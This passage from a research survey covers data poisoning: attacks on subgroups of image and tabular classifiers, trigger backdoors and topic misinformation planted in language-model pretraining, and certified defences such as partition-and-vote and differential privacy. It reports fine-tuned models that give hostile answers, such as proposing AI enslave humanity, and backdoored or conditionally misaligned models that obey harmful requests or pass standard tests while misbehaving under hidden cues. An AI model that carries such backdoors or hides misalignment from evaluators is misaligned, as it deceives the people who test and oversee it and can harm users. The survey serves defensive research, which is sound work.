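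The same model explains why network size matters most for medium-sized groups. When an attacker flips two thirds of the labels in a group of $m$, the wrong labels outnumber the right ones by $m/3$, so the attack succeeds only if $m > 3R$. Suppose $R$ is 1,000 for a small, rigid network and 100 for a large, flexible one. The attack then fails in both networks for a group of 100, succeeds only in the large network for a group of 314, and succeeds in both for a group of 5,000.

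Real networks don't minimize the 0–1 loss, and they lose accuracy gradually. The model also predicts no damage at a poisoning rate of 1, where Gupta and colleagues observed some. Still, the model shows that resistance at a rate of 2 isn't evidence that an attack is infeasible. An attacker who can only relabel existing examples runs out of labels to flip, but one who can add examples may reach a rate of 6 or 20, which is still very little data for a tiny group. An experiment that used the same number of poisoned examples for every group would test this, but Gupta and colleagues always scaled the number to the size of the group.

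Low accuracy before the attack may be another reason why accuracy on the smallest groups barely changed, since target damage can't exceed clean accuracy. The five smallest groups, with 29 to 126 training examples each, contain only toxic comments. Most comments in the dataset aren't toxic, so a model may have misclassified many of the toxic ones even before the attack. The comments in these groups also have a lot in common with toxic comments about other subjects, and those would keep their correct labels during an attack and make $R$ large.

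Even within one study, the chest X-ray results conflict on whether smaller groups are easier to attack. Kulkarni and colleagues tried three measures of how fast a group falls behind the overall model as an attacker flips more of its labels. Two had strong negative rank correlations with group size, −0.87 and −0.89 for missed pneumonia. The third, which they chose for their main results, had a weak positive correlation of 0.34 that could easily be chance. Comparing a group with the overall model also makes large groups look safer, because their own errors raise the overall rate more. If the rate of missed diagnoses rose by 50 percentage points in a group with 56% of the patients and nowhere else, the overall rate would rise by 28 points, leaving a gap of 22. For a group with 6% of the patients, the gap would be 47.

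How vulnerable a group is relative to others also depends partly on the network. In all three architectures that Kulkarni and colleagues tested, patients under 20 were the most vulnerable age group and those aged 40 to 60 were the least. But women were more vulnerable than men in one architecture and less vulnerable in the other two.

### Groups that a model cannot tell apart

A group defined by annotations may not be a neighbourhood in the model's representation. *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification* (2023) tests this explanation directly, although it studies biased labels and not deliberate attacks. It considers the case where images of sick patients in one group are mislabelled as healthy. *Subgroup separability* is how well a network can predict a patient's group from the image.

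The argument uses the law of total probability. For an image $x$, the probability of disease that a model learns is

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_a P(y \mid x, a)\, P(a \mid x),$$

where $a$ is the patient's group. If the image reveals the group, $P(a \mid x)$ is 1 for that group and 0 for the others, so the wrong labels affect only its members. If the image says nothing about the group, $P(a \mid x)$ is just the group's share of the data, and the wrong labels blend with everyone's.

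Suppose a group supplies 5% of the images and an attacker flips two thirds of the group's disease labels to healthy. For an image that clearly shows disease, a model that can identify the group learns a disease probability of 1/3 for its members and misdiagnoses them. A model that can't identify the group learns a probability of about 0.97 for every patient, so the attack fails.

Experiments support both halves of the argument. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) describes tests in which 25% of the positive examples in one group had the wrong label. Separability is usually measured by the AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. When the AUC was below 0.9, the wrong labels caused no statistically significant loss of accuracy. Above 0.9, the affected group lost more accuracy as separability rose.

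In *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* (2025), Stanley, Mehta and colleagues varied separability and size in one experiment. They trained a network to recognize dense breast tissue in mammograms taken on equipment from three manufacturers. A second network could identify the manufacturer perfectly. For comparison, they divided the images at random into three "pseudo-groups", which no network could tell apart. They then took one group at a time and mislabelled the images of 30% of its patients in one density category as non-dense. The table shows the share of dense images in the affected group that the network recognized.

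| Affected group | Share of images | Separable | Clean labels | Biased labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-group | 33% | No | 91.6% | 91.0% |
| Fujifilm | 2.7% | Yes | 92.3% | 75.0% |
| GE | 8.3% | Yes | 91.4% | 78.0% |
| Hologic | 89.0% | Yes | 91.5% | 89.8% |

Among the separable groups, the smallest lost the most, the opposite of what Gupta and colleagues found. But the small groups in the two studies differed greatly in size. The Fujifilm group had roughly 3,000 training images, about ten times the 314 comments in the other group, so it may have been large enough for the network to learn a separate rule.

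The decision threshold in Stanley and colleagues' study also favours the largest group. They used a single threshold for all images, set so that the network wrongly flagged 10% of the non-dense images in a validation set. Hologic images dominate that set, so when the wrong labels lowered the scores of Hologic images, the threshold fell too. When the validation labels were also biased, this protection disappeared, and the network recognized only 51.8% of dense Hologic images. The false alarm rate for Fujifilm images also fell, from 6.9% to 1.3%, so a separate threshold for Fujifilm images might have undone some of the damage.

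If separability exposes a group to attack, removing group information from the representation should help. *Towards Fair Medical AI* (2025) removed information about sex from representations of CT scans used to predict lung cancer, then flipped up to 100% of the labels for one sex. A measure of the difference in error rates between the sexes stayed at or below 0.046 with the modified representation and rose with the original. But the difference can stay small even when the attack does a lot of damage, because wrong labels can harm both sexes equally when the model can't separate them. By the formula above, flipping every label for half of the patients would leave such a model with no information about the disease.

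Poor separability can also cause an attack to harm a group other than its target. When Kulkarni and colleagues flipped labels for girls and young women up to age 20, the network's performance on them didn't fall below its overall performance, but its performance on boys and young men of the same age did. This could be chance, because the targeted group had only 433 training images and 137 test images. It could also have happened because the network recognized youth more easily than sex.

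### Locality in different kinds of model

Gupta and colleagues compared models of different sizes, but a small model can also be very local. Alparslan (2026), in *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models*, attacked five kinds of model on 30 two-label datasets. The attacker chose one row of a table as the target, then replaced one to five of at most 2,400 labelled rows with exact copies of the target that had the wrong label. Because the attack targets a single input, it tests how strongly a prediction depends on the nearest possible example, not whether damage spreads through a group.

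Two of the models, TabICL and TabPFN, were *tabular foundation models*, networks that read a table of labelled rows and predict the label of a new row without further training. A single poisoned copy changed 53% of TabICL's correct predictions and 65% of TabPFN's. Three copies changed almost all of them. CatBoost, which combines many small decision trees, was about as vulnerable. A random forest, which averages the outputs of many separately trained trees, changed its prediction almost every time, while logistic regression hardly ever did.

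Adding copies with the correct label changed almost no predictions, so the wrong label caused the effect. Performance on other rows stayed nearly the same. Most of the targets that withstood even five poisoned copies already had an exact duplicate in the table with the correct label, so for these rows the attacker had to outweigh clean data.

The random forest was more vulnerable than either pretrained network, so parameter count doesn't explain this ordering. Each tree divides the inputs into small regions and predicts from the training labels in the region where the new input falls, so a copy of the target usually lands in the same region as the target. Logistic regression fits one boundary to the whole table, so a few wrong labels among 2,400 rows barely move it.

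## Local dependence and poisoning in language models

The classifiers discussed so far took photographs or table rows as inputs. A large language model takes a passage of text and predicts the next *token*, which is a word or part of a word. Two passages can resemble each other in wording, subject, format or meaning. Developers first train the model on a huge collection of mostly web text (*pretraining*), then *fine-tune* it on a much smaller set of examples, for instance to make it follow instructions. An attacker can poison either stage, and how far the damage spreads depends on which kind of resemblance affects the model's predictions.

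### Shared words and shared meaning

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse et al., 2023) estimates how much individual pretraining passages affected the answers of four models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. In the smallest model, the most influential passages often shared only words with the query. For a school arithmetic problem about a girl selling clips, one of them was a legal document about the clips that hold an elevator car. In the largest model, the top passages for the same problem worked through other mathematical questions. English passages that affected an answer in English had almost no effect on the smallest model's answer to the same question in Korean or Turkish, but this effect grew with model size.

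A small share of passages carried much of the influence, but no single passage determined an answer. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of passages carried between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. In the largest model, adding another copy of a passage would rarely have multiplied an answer's probability by more than about 1.1. Feldman and Zhang, by contrast, found many photographs that a network classified correctly largely because of one training image.

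Word overlap still matters in newer models. For each of 100 queries, *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior* (Anders, Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues, 2026) ranked 100,000 training documents by estimated influence and, separately, by a standard search-engine formula that counts matching words. For a model with about a billion parameters, the two top-100 lists shared 11% of their documents, compared with 0.1% for unrelated rankings. Matching words therefore help predict influence, but they miss most of the influential documents. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026) found that word overlap also shapes models' internal representations at every depth, so the shift towards meaning in larger models is probably incomplete.

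All of these rankings rely on approximations. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that influence functions performed poorly in most settings they tried. Sindlinger and colleagues therefore checked the estimates by training small models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, removing the sentences that should have taught a particular fact or grammatical pattern, and retraining.

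For some grammatical patterns, the dependence was strong. Accuracy on words such as "anymore", which normally need a negation, fell from 86% to 54%, close to chance. The dependence was weaker for facts. A model trained on Wikipedia had learned about 660 of the 3,221 facts that its training text supported. Sindlinger and colleagues removed every sentence they could find that named both parts of a fact, such as Paris and France, along with many that named only one. The retrained model lost 261 of the facts and kept the rest. It may have guessed some of the remaining answers from a short list of candidates, and the filter may have missed some sentences. Across the lost facts, only 19% of the ten most influential sentences named both parts, while 66% named just one.

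Larger models may rely more on training text that states the fact they are predicting. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) found that influential examples stated the fact more often as models grew and trained on more text, although many still did not.

### False text about a topic

The closest equivalent of a subpopulation attack in text is one that targets a topic. The attacker wants wrong or slanted answers whenever someone asks about a certain company, disease or event, and normal answers otherwise.

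Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, tested this with pairs of rival companies and brands, such as Boeing and Airbus. They pretrained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text that contained a little praise for one company over its rival. The bias spread to questions about the same companies that weren't in the poison. On these questions, the largest model preferred the favoured company 52.5% of the time without poison, 63.7% when poison made up 0.001% of the training tokens, and 71.5% at 0.1%. After instruction tuning on clean data, however, the increases shrank to between 2 and 3 percentage points.

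Training a language model on a false fact doesn't necessarily change its answers to every question that depends on that fact. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models on statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with 1,000 statements per false fact. For comparison, they trained the same models in the same way on the true capitals. On direct questions, the poisoned models preferred the false capital at least 95.8% of the time.

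Tian and Rizoiu then tested the same facts indirectly. A simple program picked a country's capital from eight cities, using only the model's yes-or-no answers to questions such as whether the capital was one of four named cities. It chose the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than it did after truthful training. The poison had mostly changed answers to questions worded much like the training statements, but it also did some wider damage. With one nine-billion-parameter model, the program's accuracy fell from 88% to 62%, and most of the additional errors were cities the poison had never named as the capital.

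The falsehoods had little effect on standard benchmark scores. On MMLU, a test of 14,042 questions across many academic subjects, a model trained on false capitals scored 4.4 points below the original. A model given matching training on true statements lost almost as much, so the false content accounted for only 0.3 points. For a false medical fact about the spleen, the corresponding difference was 0.2 points. A developer who compared only the original and poisoned models would see a large drop and could easily misread its cause. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* (2024) inserted false facts by directly editing 1.1% of a model's weights, and the model's performance on other biomedical tasks held steady.

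Real misinformation spread more readily than the invented capitals. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts claimed that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson, when police had charged 24 people over deliberately lit fires. Tian and Rizoiu trained a model on such posts and prompted it for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires. It produced claims of arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, against 3 after training on corrected posts and 1 after training on neutral text. Most of these prompts didn't mention arson. The answers often contained the story without the false number, so a test that checked only for the number would have missed much of the effect.

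### A near-constant number of documents

Attacks that use a trigger phrase can succeed with about the same number of poisoned documents even as the training set grows. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The poisoned documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, while 100 were not enough. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, which trained on more than 20 times as much clean text.

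One possible explanation is that clean text does little to counteract the attack. Another is that it dilutes the poison, but larger models make up for this by learning more from each document. Souly and colleagues' other experiments favour the first. They trained the 600-million- and two-billion-parameter models on half and double the usual amount of text, and the attack was about equally effective. They also fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack's success.

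Later work supports the importance of the number of poisoned examples, but the number needed is not always 250. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 fine-tuning runs that tried to make a four-billion-parameter model issue hidden commands. No run succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when these made up 49% of the data, and success became common at about 1,000. Model size can also matter. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), a model with seven billion parameters needed fewer poisoned examples than one with 1.5 billion. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), the attack's success rate rose steadily as models grew from 0.6 to four billion parameters.

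Souly and colleagues didn't test whether their backdoors would survive the fine-tuning that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. In a smaller experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor. An attacker would also need to get the poisoned documents into the training set. Graf and colleagues estimate that a comment planted on a randomly chosen web page has about a 0.13% chance of being included, so getting 250 poisoned documents in would take roughly 190,000 such comments.

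### Triggers as artificial groups

Local dependence may explain the near-constant count. A trigger defines a group of inputs, namely all the texts that contain it. The counting model from the previous section puts the attacker's minimum at $m + R + 1$ poisoned examples, for $m$ clean examples in the group and $R$ extra errors elsewhere. If the trigger is rare enough, $m$ is close to zero however large the corpus is. $R$ is also close to zero if the model can recognise the trigger, because it can then change its behaviour on those inputs alone. Feldman's theory adds a reason why the model learns the pattern at all, which is that the poisoned documents form a rare group with consistent labels, and an accurate learner must fit such groups.

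The counting model predicts that one document is enough, so it doesn't explain why the attack took 250. A network learns through many small updates, and it needs a certain number of them to connect the phrase with the behaviour. Souly and colleagues found that attacks needed more poisoned examples when each update included many of them. They suggest that an attack's success depends on the number of successive updates on poisoned data.

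For a natural topic, $m$ grows with the corpus. Suppose one document in a million discusses a certain disease. A corpus of ten million documents would have ten about the disease, and 250 false ones would outnumber them 25 to 1. A corpus of ten billion would have 10,000, and the same 250 false ones would make up 2.4% of the documents on the subject. A trigger phrase that only the attacker uses would appear in no clean documents in either corpus.

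The results for rival companies seem at first to contradict this. Graf and colleagues gave each model about 40 training tokens per parameter, so larger models received more poisoned text at the same share of poison. Their figures also let us compare models at nearly equal amounts of poison. The last two columns show the increase in preference for the favoured company, in percentage points.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Poisoned tokens | After pretraining | After instruction tuning |
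|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 2.6 billion | 0.26 million | 9.5 | 5.5 |
| 709 million | 28 billion | 0.28 million | 11.1 | 1.5 |
| 65 million | 2.6 billion | 2.6 million | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 709 million | 28 billion | 2.8 million | 17.6 | 2.7 |

After pretraining, the amount of poison predicted the effect much better than its share of the corpus did, even though ordinary web text often mentions these companies. This is probably because the clean text didn't favour either company. Unpoisoned models chose the company favoured by the poison 52% to 55% of the time, so there was no clear preference for the poison to overcome. A document that only mentions Airbus doesn't count against the claim that Boeing is better. The relevant $m$ is the number of documents that answer the same question, minus those that already agree with the attacker. The larger model may also have learned more from each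 poisoned passage.

Most clean documents about a well-established fact agree on it, and a larger corpus contains more such documents. None of these experiments tested this case directly. A direct test would keep the number of false documents about such a fact fixed while enlarging the clean corpus.

*Layer of Truth* (2025) reports a result that conflicts with the idea that a model simply adopts whichever claim appears in more documents. It continued the pretraining of existing models on false statements, and common, concrete facts shifted more than specialised ones, although the common facts presumably had more clean documents supporting them. The order of training may explain this. The models had trained on most of their clean text before the poisoned text, so the clean text was no longer there to counteract each new update.

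### Narrow training with broad effects

Some fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour on inputs that share neither subject nor wording with the training data. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security flaws. According to Nature Asia's Japanese summary of their *Nature* paper, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of unrelated questions, for example proposing that AI should enslave humanity. The original model gave no such answers. Betley and colleagues call this *emergent misalignment*.

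A locally dependent learner could not behave this way, because its answers about philosophy would depend only on training text about philosophy. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026) describes an even more extreme case. Researchers had a model with emergent misalignment generate sequences of numbers, removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, and trained another model on the rest. The second model could become misaligned too.

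The effect is broad but not uniform. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned several models on insecure code or bad advice and tested them on 822 ordinary chatbot prompts. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far each prompt lay from the average training prompt in the model's internal representation. After fine-tuning, the models gave less harmful answers to prompts that lay farther away, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and training data. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found that a model's activations before fine-tuning could predict which questions would draw bad answers.

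These results suggest that the dependence is still partly local in the model's representation, where a philosophy question may be closer to insecure code than their subjects would suggest. But the pattern is less regular than the correlation of −0.73 implies. Li, Dai and colleagues calculated it from averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, at the layer where it was strongest. For three of the four training sets, nearby prompts were also more open-ended, which leaves more room for a harmful answer. And when the researchers reworded prompts without changing the meaning, distance no longer predicted how the answers would change.

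Influence is also spread over more examples than in the image experiments. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, and about 45% of its answers to a set of test questions were then misaligned. Removing the most influential fifth of the examples lowered this only to about 40%, while removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%. Training on a random 5% of the data, about 300 examples, was enough to produce roughly the full effect, so almost any few hundred examples could stand in for the rest. Removing influential photographs did far more damage in Feldman and Zhang's experiment because few other images could take their place.

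### What keeps an effect local

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) calls the cause of this broad generalisation an open question. The experiments suggest that one important difference between the local and broad cases is whether the training data includes examples that penalise the model for spreading the change.

Pretraining data includes billions of words of ordinary text, so a model that produced gibberish everywhere would have an enormous loss. Changing only what follows the trigger fits the poisoned documents with the least increase in loss on the rest of the data. A fine-tuning set that consists entirely of insecure code contains no ordinary text, so a model that has become worse only at code and one that has become worse at everything can fit it equally well. In the counting model, $R$ is zero for both. Paulo and colleagues cite work that kept the misalignment narrow by adding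 a penalty for departing from the original model's behaviour, which raises the loss for broader changes as ordinary text does in pretraining.

Backdoor experiments support this explanation. Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning data paired every harmful request containing the trigger with a counterpart that lacked the trigger and that the model had to refuse. The fine-tuned models kept refusing when the trigger was absent. In *SilentCall*, the benign examples limited the backdoor behavior to inputs containing the trigger. When poisoned examples outnumbered benign ones, the model began to misbehave without the trigger.

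The content and form of the examples also matter. An earlier paper by Betley and colleagues, *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), reports that the insecure code didn't cause broad misalignment if the prompts gave a harmless reason for it, such as a class on computer security, so that it was no longer evidence of bad intent. Li, Dai and colleagues rewrote advice as code and code as advice while keeping the content the same, and misalignment fell by 52.5% on average. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once, but largely because the good and bad responses differed in length.

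Adding good data to a bad fine-tuning set can therefore confine misalignment to inputs that standard tests don't cover, much as clean data confines a backdoor to its trigger. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues found that models trained on such a mixture could pass standard tests, but when a prompt contained certain contextual cues, they gave the same broad range of harmful answers as models trained on the bad data alone.

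## Guarantees against poisoned examples and their cost to rare groups

Standard tests can miss misbehaviour that only certain prompts bring out, and filters that catch one kind of poison let other kinds through. A *pointwise certificate* proves that a model's prediction on one input cannot change unless more than a stated number of training examples are poisoned, whatever the attacker puts in them. Most methods that produce certificates limit how much a few training examples can influence the model. A rare group has only a few training examples, so these methods tend to make the model less accurate on that group.

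### Partition and vote

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training set into $k$ parts, trains a separate model on each part and combines their predictions by vote. A hash function assigns each example to a part based only on that example's content, so an attacker who adds an example can't move others to different parts. For images, the function adds up the pixel values and takes the remainder after division by $k$. The method also fixes the random seeds and sorts each part before training, so that each model depends only on the examples in its part.

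Adding or removing one training example then changes at most one model. In the worst case, that model's vote moves from the winning label to the runner-up, which narrows the gap between them by two. If $n_c$ models vote for the winning label $c$, the prediction at $x$ withstands

$$\rho(x) = \left\lfloor \frac{n_c - \max_{c' \neq c}\left(n_{c'} + \mathbb{1}[c' < c]\right)}{2} \right\rfloor$$

additions or removals. The term $\mathbb{1}[c' < c]$ is 1 if the rival label has a smaller index and 0 otherwise, because ties go to the smaller index.

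Suppose 36 of 50 models vote "cat", 9 vote "dog" and 5 vote for other labels. The gap is 27, so the certificate is 13. After 13 changed votes, "cat" still leads by 23 to 22, and a 14th could reverse the result. Altering an existing example counts as one removal and one addition, because the altered version may land in a different part, so the certificate covers only six alterations.

The certificate can't exceed $k/2$. A larger certificate requires more models, so each model gets less data. The table gives some of Levine and Feizi's results for handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and German traffic signs. The last column gives the number of additions or removals at which half of the test images still have a correct, certified prediction.

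| Data | Models | Images per model | Accuracy without poison | Median certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 44.5% | None |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 784 | 89.2% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 392 | 55.9% | 4 |

Digits are easy enough to classify that 20 images per model are enough for an accurate vote. Each of the 3,000 models is right only about half the time, but their vote is right 93% of the time. On CIFAR-10, the certificates are too small to rule out known attacks. Jagielski and colleagues' most damaging attack on a fine-tuned network added about 144 images, while the median certificate covers 9 at best.

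The results improve greatly if the attacker can change labels but not images. The developer can then learn a representation from all the images without their labels, so each model only has to learn a linear classifier from the labels in its part of the data. On CIFAR-10, 1,000 such models reached 89.0% accuracy with a median certificate of 392 label flips. This version offers no guarantee against Jagielski and colleagues' attacker, who adds new images.

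### Getting more from the votes

Many later defenses build on partition-and-vote. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) gets larger certificates by reusing each example in several models according to a fixed pattern. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) also lists bagging, which trains the models on independent random samples and gives guarantees that hold with high probability. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, April 2026) still described partitioning as the state of the art against general poisoning.

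Mohgaonkar and colleagues' own method drops Levine and Feizi's pessimistic assumption that a single poisoned example can make a model vote for any label. It calculates how many label flips each model withstands, then finds the set of models an attacker could corrupt with the fewest flips. Suppose ten models vote 8 to 2, ties go to the current winner, and changing any one model's vote takes 40 flips. The attacker must change four votes to change the winner. Levine and Feizi's method certifies the prediction against 3 flips, and the new method certifies it against 159, one less than $4 \times 40$.

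With this method, the median number of certified label flips on CIFAR-10 was up to 26.5% higher with ten partitions than with 1,000. Using fewer partitions matters for rare groups because a group of 20 examples has about two in each of ten partitions. However, the calculation covers only label flips, and the main results are for idealised, infinitely wide networks, whose training is mathematically equivalent to a simpler kernel method.

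Knowing more about the models can't give a group a stronger guarantee than its own data supports. Suppose the ten models are locally dependent and each has two correctly labelled examples from the group in its part of the data. Flipping both labels in six of the parts changes the result, so no valid certificate can guarantee the group's result against 12 flips.

*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) extends voting to language models. The models vote on each token, and a changed token affects every token after it, so a certificate for a single token isn't enough. The paper also distinguishes *stability*, which means that no token changes, from *validity*, which means that the output doesn't become one of a set of harmful outputs.

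Validity can be much easier to guarantee. Suppose 80 models cast 40 votes for one harmless word, 35 for another and 5 for a harmful one. An attacker can change the winner by corrupting three models, but must corrupt 23 to make the harmful word win outright, because that requires taking votes from both harmless words.

Ghitu and Wicker certified that an AI agent's calls to software tools would stay valid if an attacker changed up to 0.5% of the training data. In practical backdoor tests, voting among an ensemble of models also reduced the attack's success rate from 40–48% to below 6%. However, every model has to run for each token. Fine-tuning only part of each model makes this faster but weakens the guarantees.

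### Votes among neighbours

A nearest-neighbour classifier already holds a vote, so it needs no extra models. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, prove that if the top two labels $a$ and $b$ receive $s_a$ and $s_b$ votes among the $k$ nearest neighbours, the prediction withstands

$$\left\lceil \frac{s_a - s_b + \mathbb{1}[a > b]}{2} \right\rceil - 1$$

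poisoned examples. (Here ties go to the larger index.) A new example can displace one neighbour, and deleting a neighbour lets in the next nearest example, so each change replaces at most one vote. An alteration also replaces at most one, whereas under partition-and-vote it can corrupt two models. In the earlier example with five neighbours that all agreed, the formula gives a certificate of 2, which matches the three examples that the attack needed.

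Useful certificates need far more than five neighbours. Jia and colleagues used $k = 5{,}000$, the number of training images per class in CIFAR-10. A smaller $k$ gave higher accuracy without poison, but certified accuracy fell faster as poisoning increased. They also tested a variant in which every training example within a fixed distance votes, choosing parameters that gave it and partition-and-vote similar accuracy on clean data. When the attacker could poison 1,000 MNIST examples, the variant's certified accuracy was 40.8 percentage points higher than that of partition-and-vote.

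A better measure of similarity also improves certified accuracy. Jia and colleagues replaced simple image features with those of CLIP, a network trained on 400 million captioned images. This raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 500 poisoned examples by 43 percentage points. But the guarantee then holds only if nobody poisoned CLIP's training data.

### Differential privacy as enforced stability

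*Differential privacy* began as a way to protect the people whose records are in a dataset. A randomised learner $A$ is $(\epsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for any two training sets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one example and any set $S$ of models,

$$\Pr[A(D) \in S] \le e^{\epsilon} \Pr[A(D') \in S] + \delta.$$

Anyone who sees the model can then learn little about whether a particular record was in the data. The definition is also a strong form of uniform stability. If $S$ is the set of models that misclassify a given input, one training example can barely change the probability of an error on that input. When $\delta = 0$, the change is at most $1 - e^{-\epsilon}$.

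An attacker who changes $k$ examples can do so one at a time, and each change multiplies the bound by $e^{\epsilon}$. Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, used this argument to show that privacy can serve as a defence against poisoning. Suppose training on clean data gives a model that classifies an input correctly with probability 0.95. With $\delta = 0$, after $k$ changes the probability of an error is at most $0.05\,e^{k\epsilon}$, and the probability of a correct answer is at least $0.95\,e^{-k\epsilon}$, which becomes very small as $k$ grows but never reaches zero.

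In practice $\delta$ is positive, and the guarantee does run out. Ma and colleagues' formula for this case puts the lower bound on a correct answer at zero once

$$k \ge \frac{1}{\epsilon} \ln\left(1 + \frac{0.95\,(e^{\epsilon} - 1)}{\delta}\right).$$

The table uses $\delta = 10^{-6}$.

| $\epsilon$ | Most poisons with a correct answer guaranteed at least half the time | Poisons at which the guarantee is empty |
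|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 23 | 116 |
| 1 | 2 | 15 |
| 6.23 | 0 | 4 |

At $\epsilon = 6.23$, a single poisoned example lowers the guaranteed probability of a correct answer from 95% to 0.2%. The guarantee is a lower bound, so one example may do less damage than this. Ma and colleagues attacked private learners, but their attacks did less damage than the theory allows, either because the defence is stronger than the bound implies or because better attacks exist.

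The probabilities are over the randomness in training, so the guarantee, unlike a voting certificate, provides no certainty about the particular model a developer ends up with.

### The uneven cost of private training

The value 6.23 comes from an experiment in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2019). They cut the number of 8s in the MNIST training set from 5,851 to 500 and trained a small network with and without differential privacy. The network recognised 99% of 2s and 97% of 8s without privacy, but 98% of 2s and only 77% of 8s with it. Privacy therefore lowered accuracy on the rare digit by 20 percentage points, and a single poisoned example is enough to remove nearly all of the poisoning guarantee it provided.

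DP-SGD, the usual private training method, changes each step of gradient descent by *clipping* each example's gradient to a maximum length and then adding random noise to the total. Both changes make rare classes harder to learn. Early in ordinary training, the average gradient for the 8s had a length of 12, compared with less than 3 for common digits, so clipping removed more of it. A batch of 256 images also contained only two or three 8s, so the noise could easily outweigh their combined gradient. With clipping alone, accuracy on the 8s was 93%, so most of the drop in accuracy appeared only when Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also added noise.

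The definition of differential privacy doesn't require a loss this large. When $\delta = 0$, it limits an example's memorization score to $1 - e^{-\epsilon}$. At $\epsilon = 0.1$ the limit is 0.10, so a group's only example can hardly affect the prediction for that group, and Feldman's theorem implies a loss of accuracy on long-tailed data. At $\epsilon = 6.23$ the limit is 0.998, which allows almost complete memorization. The loss on the 8s therefore comes from the training method. A better method might avoid some of it at the same $\epsilon$, but no method can avoid some loss on long-tailed data at an $\epsilon$ small enough to stop dozens of poisoned examples.

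Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found similar gaps for darker-skinned faces, tweets in African-American English and rarely photographed species. One class of animals with relatively few photographs did well with and without private training, so size isn't the only factor. *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) reports an even larger gap in one test, where accuracy fell by 68 points on an underrepresented class and 7 on the others. On two tables of census-type data, however, the minority group did not always lose more accuracy. The paper suggests that the loss also depends on how complex a group's data is for the model.

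Private training doesn't limit every group's influence equally. *Individual Privacy Accounting for Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2022) calculates a separate $\epsilon$ for each training example. On CIFAR-10, the average $\epsilon$ was 44.2% higher for cats, the class with the lowest accuracy, than for cars, the class with the highest. A higher $\epsilon$ means a looser limit on how much one example can affect the model, so the classes that a private model classifies least accurately also tend to have the weakest guarantees.

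Voting can also provide privacy. In a method called PATE, models trained on separate parts of the data vote, and noise added to the votes hides the effect of any one example. According to the survey *SoK: Taming the Triangle* (2023), PATE also lowers accuracy more for some groups than for others, but the differences are smaller than with DP-SGD at a similar level of privacy. These differences are smallest with an intermediate number of models.

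### Certifying an ordinary training run

Voting and private training replace the developer's chosen learner, while other methods keep it and analyse what poison could do to it. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) maintains an interval for each weight that contains every value the weight could have under any allowed attack. At each training step, it bounds the gradient of every example in the batch over those intervals. For each weight, it then assumes that the attacker poisons whichever $n$ examples would move that weight most, and widens the interval accordingly. If every model within the final intervals gives an input the same label, that prediction is certified against those attacks.

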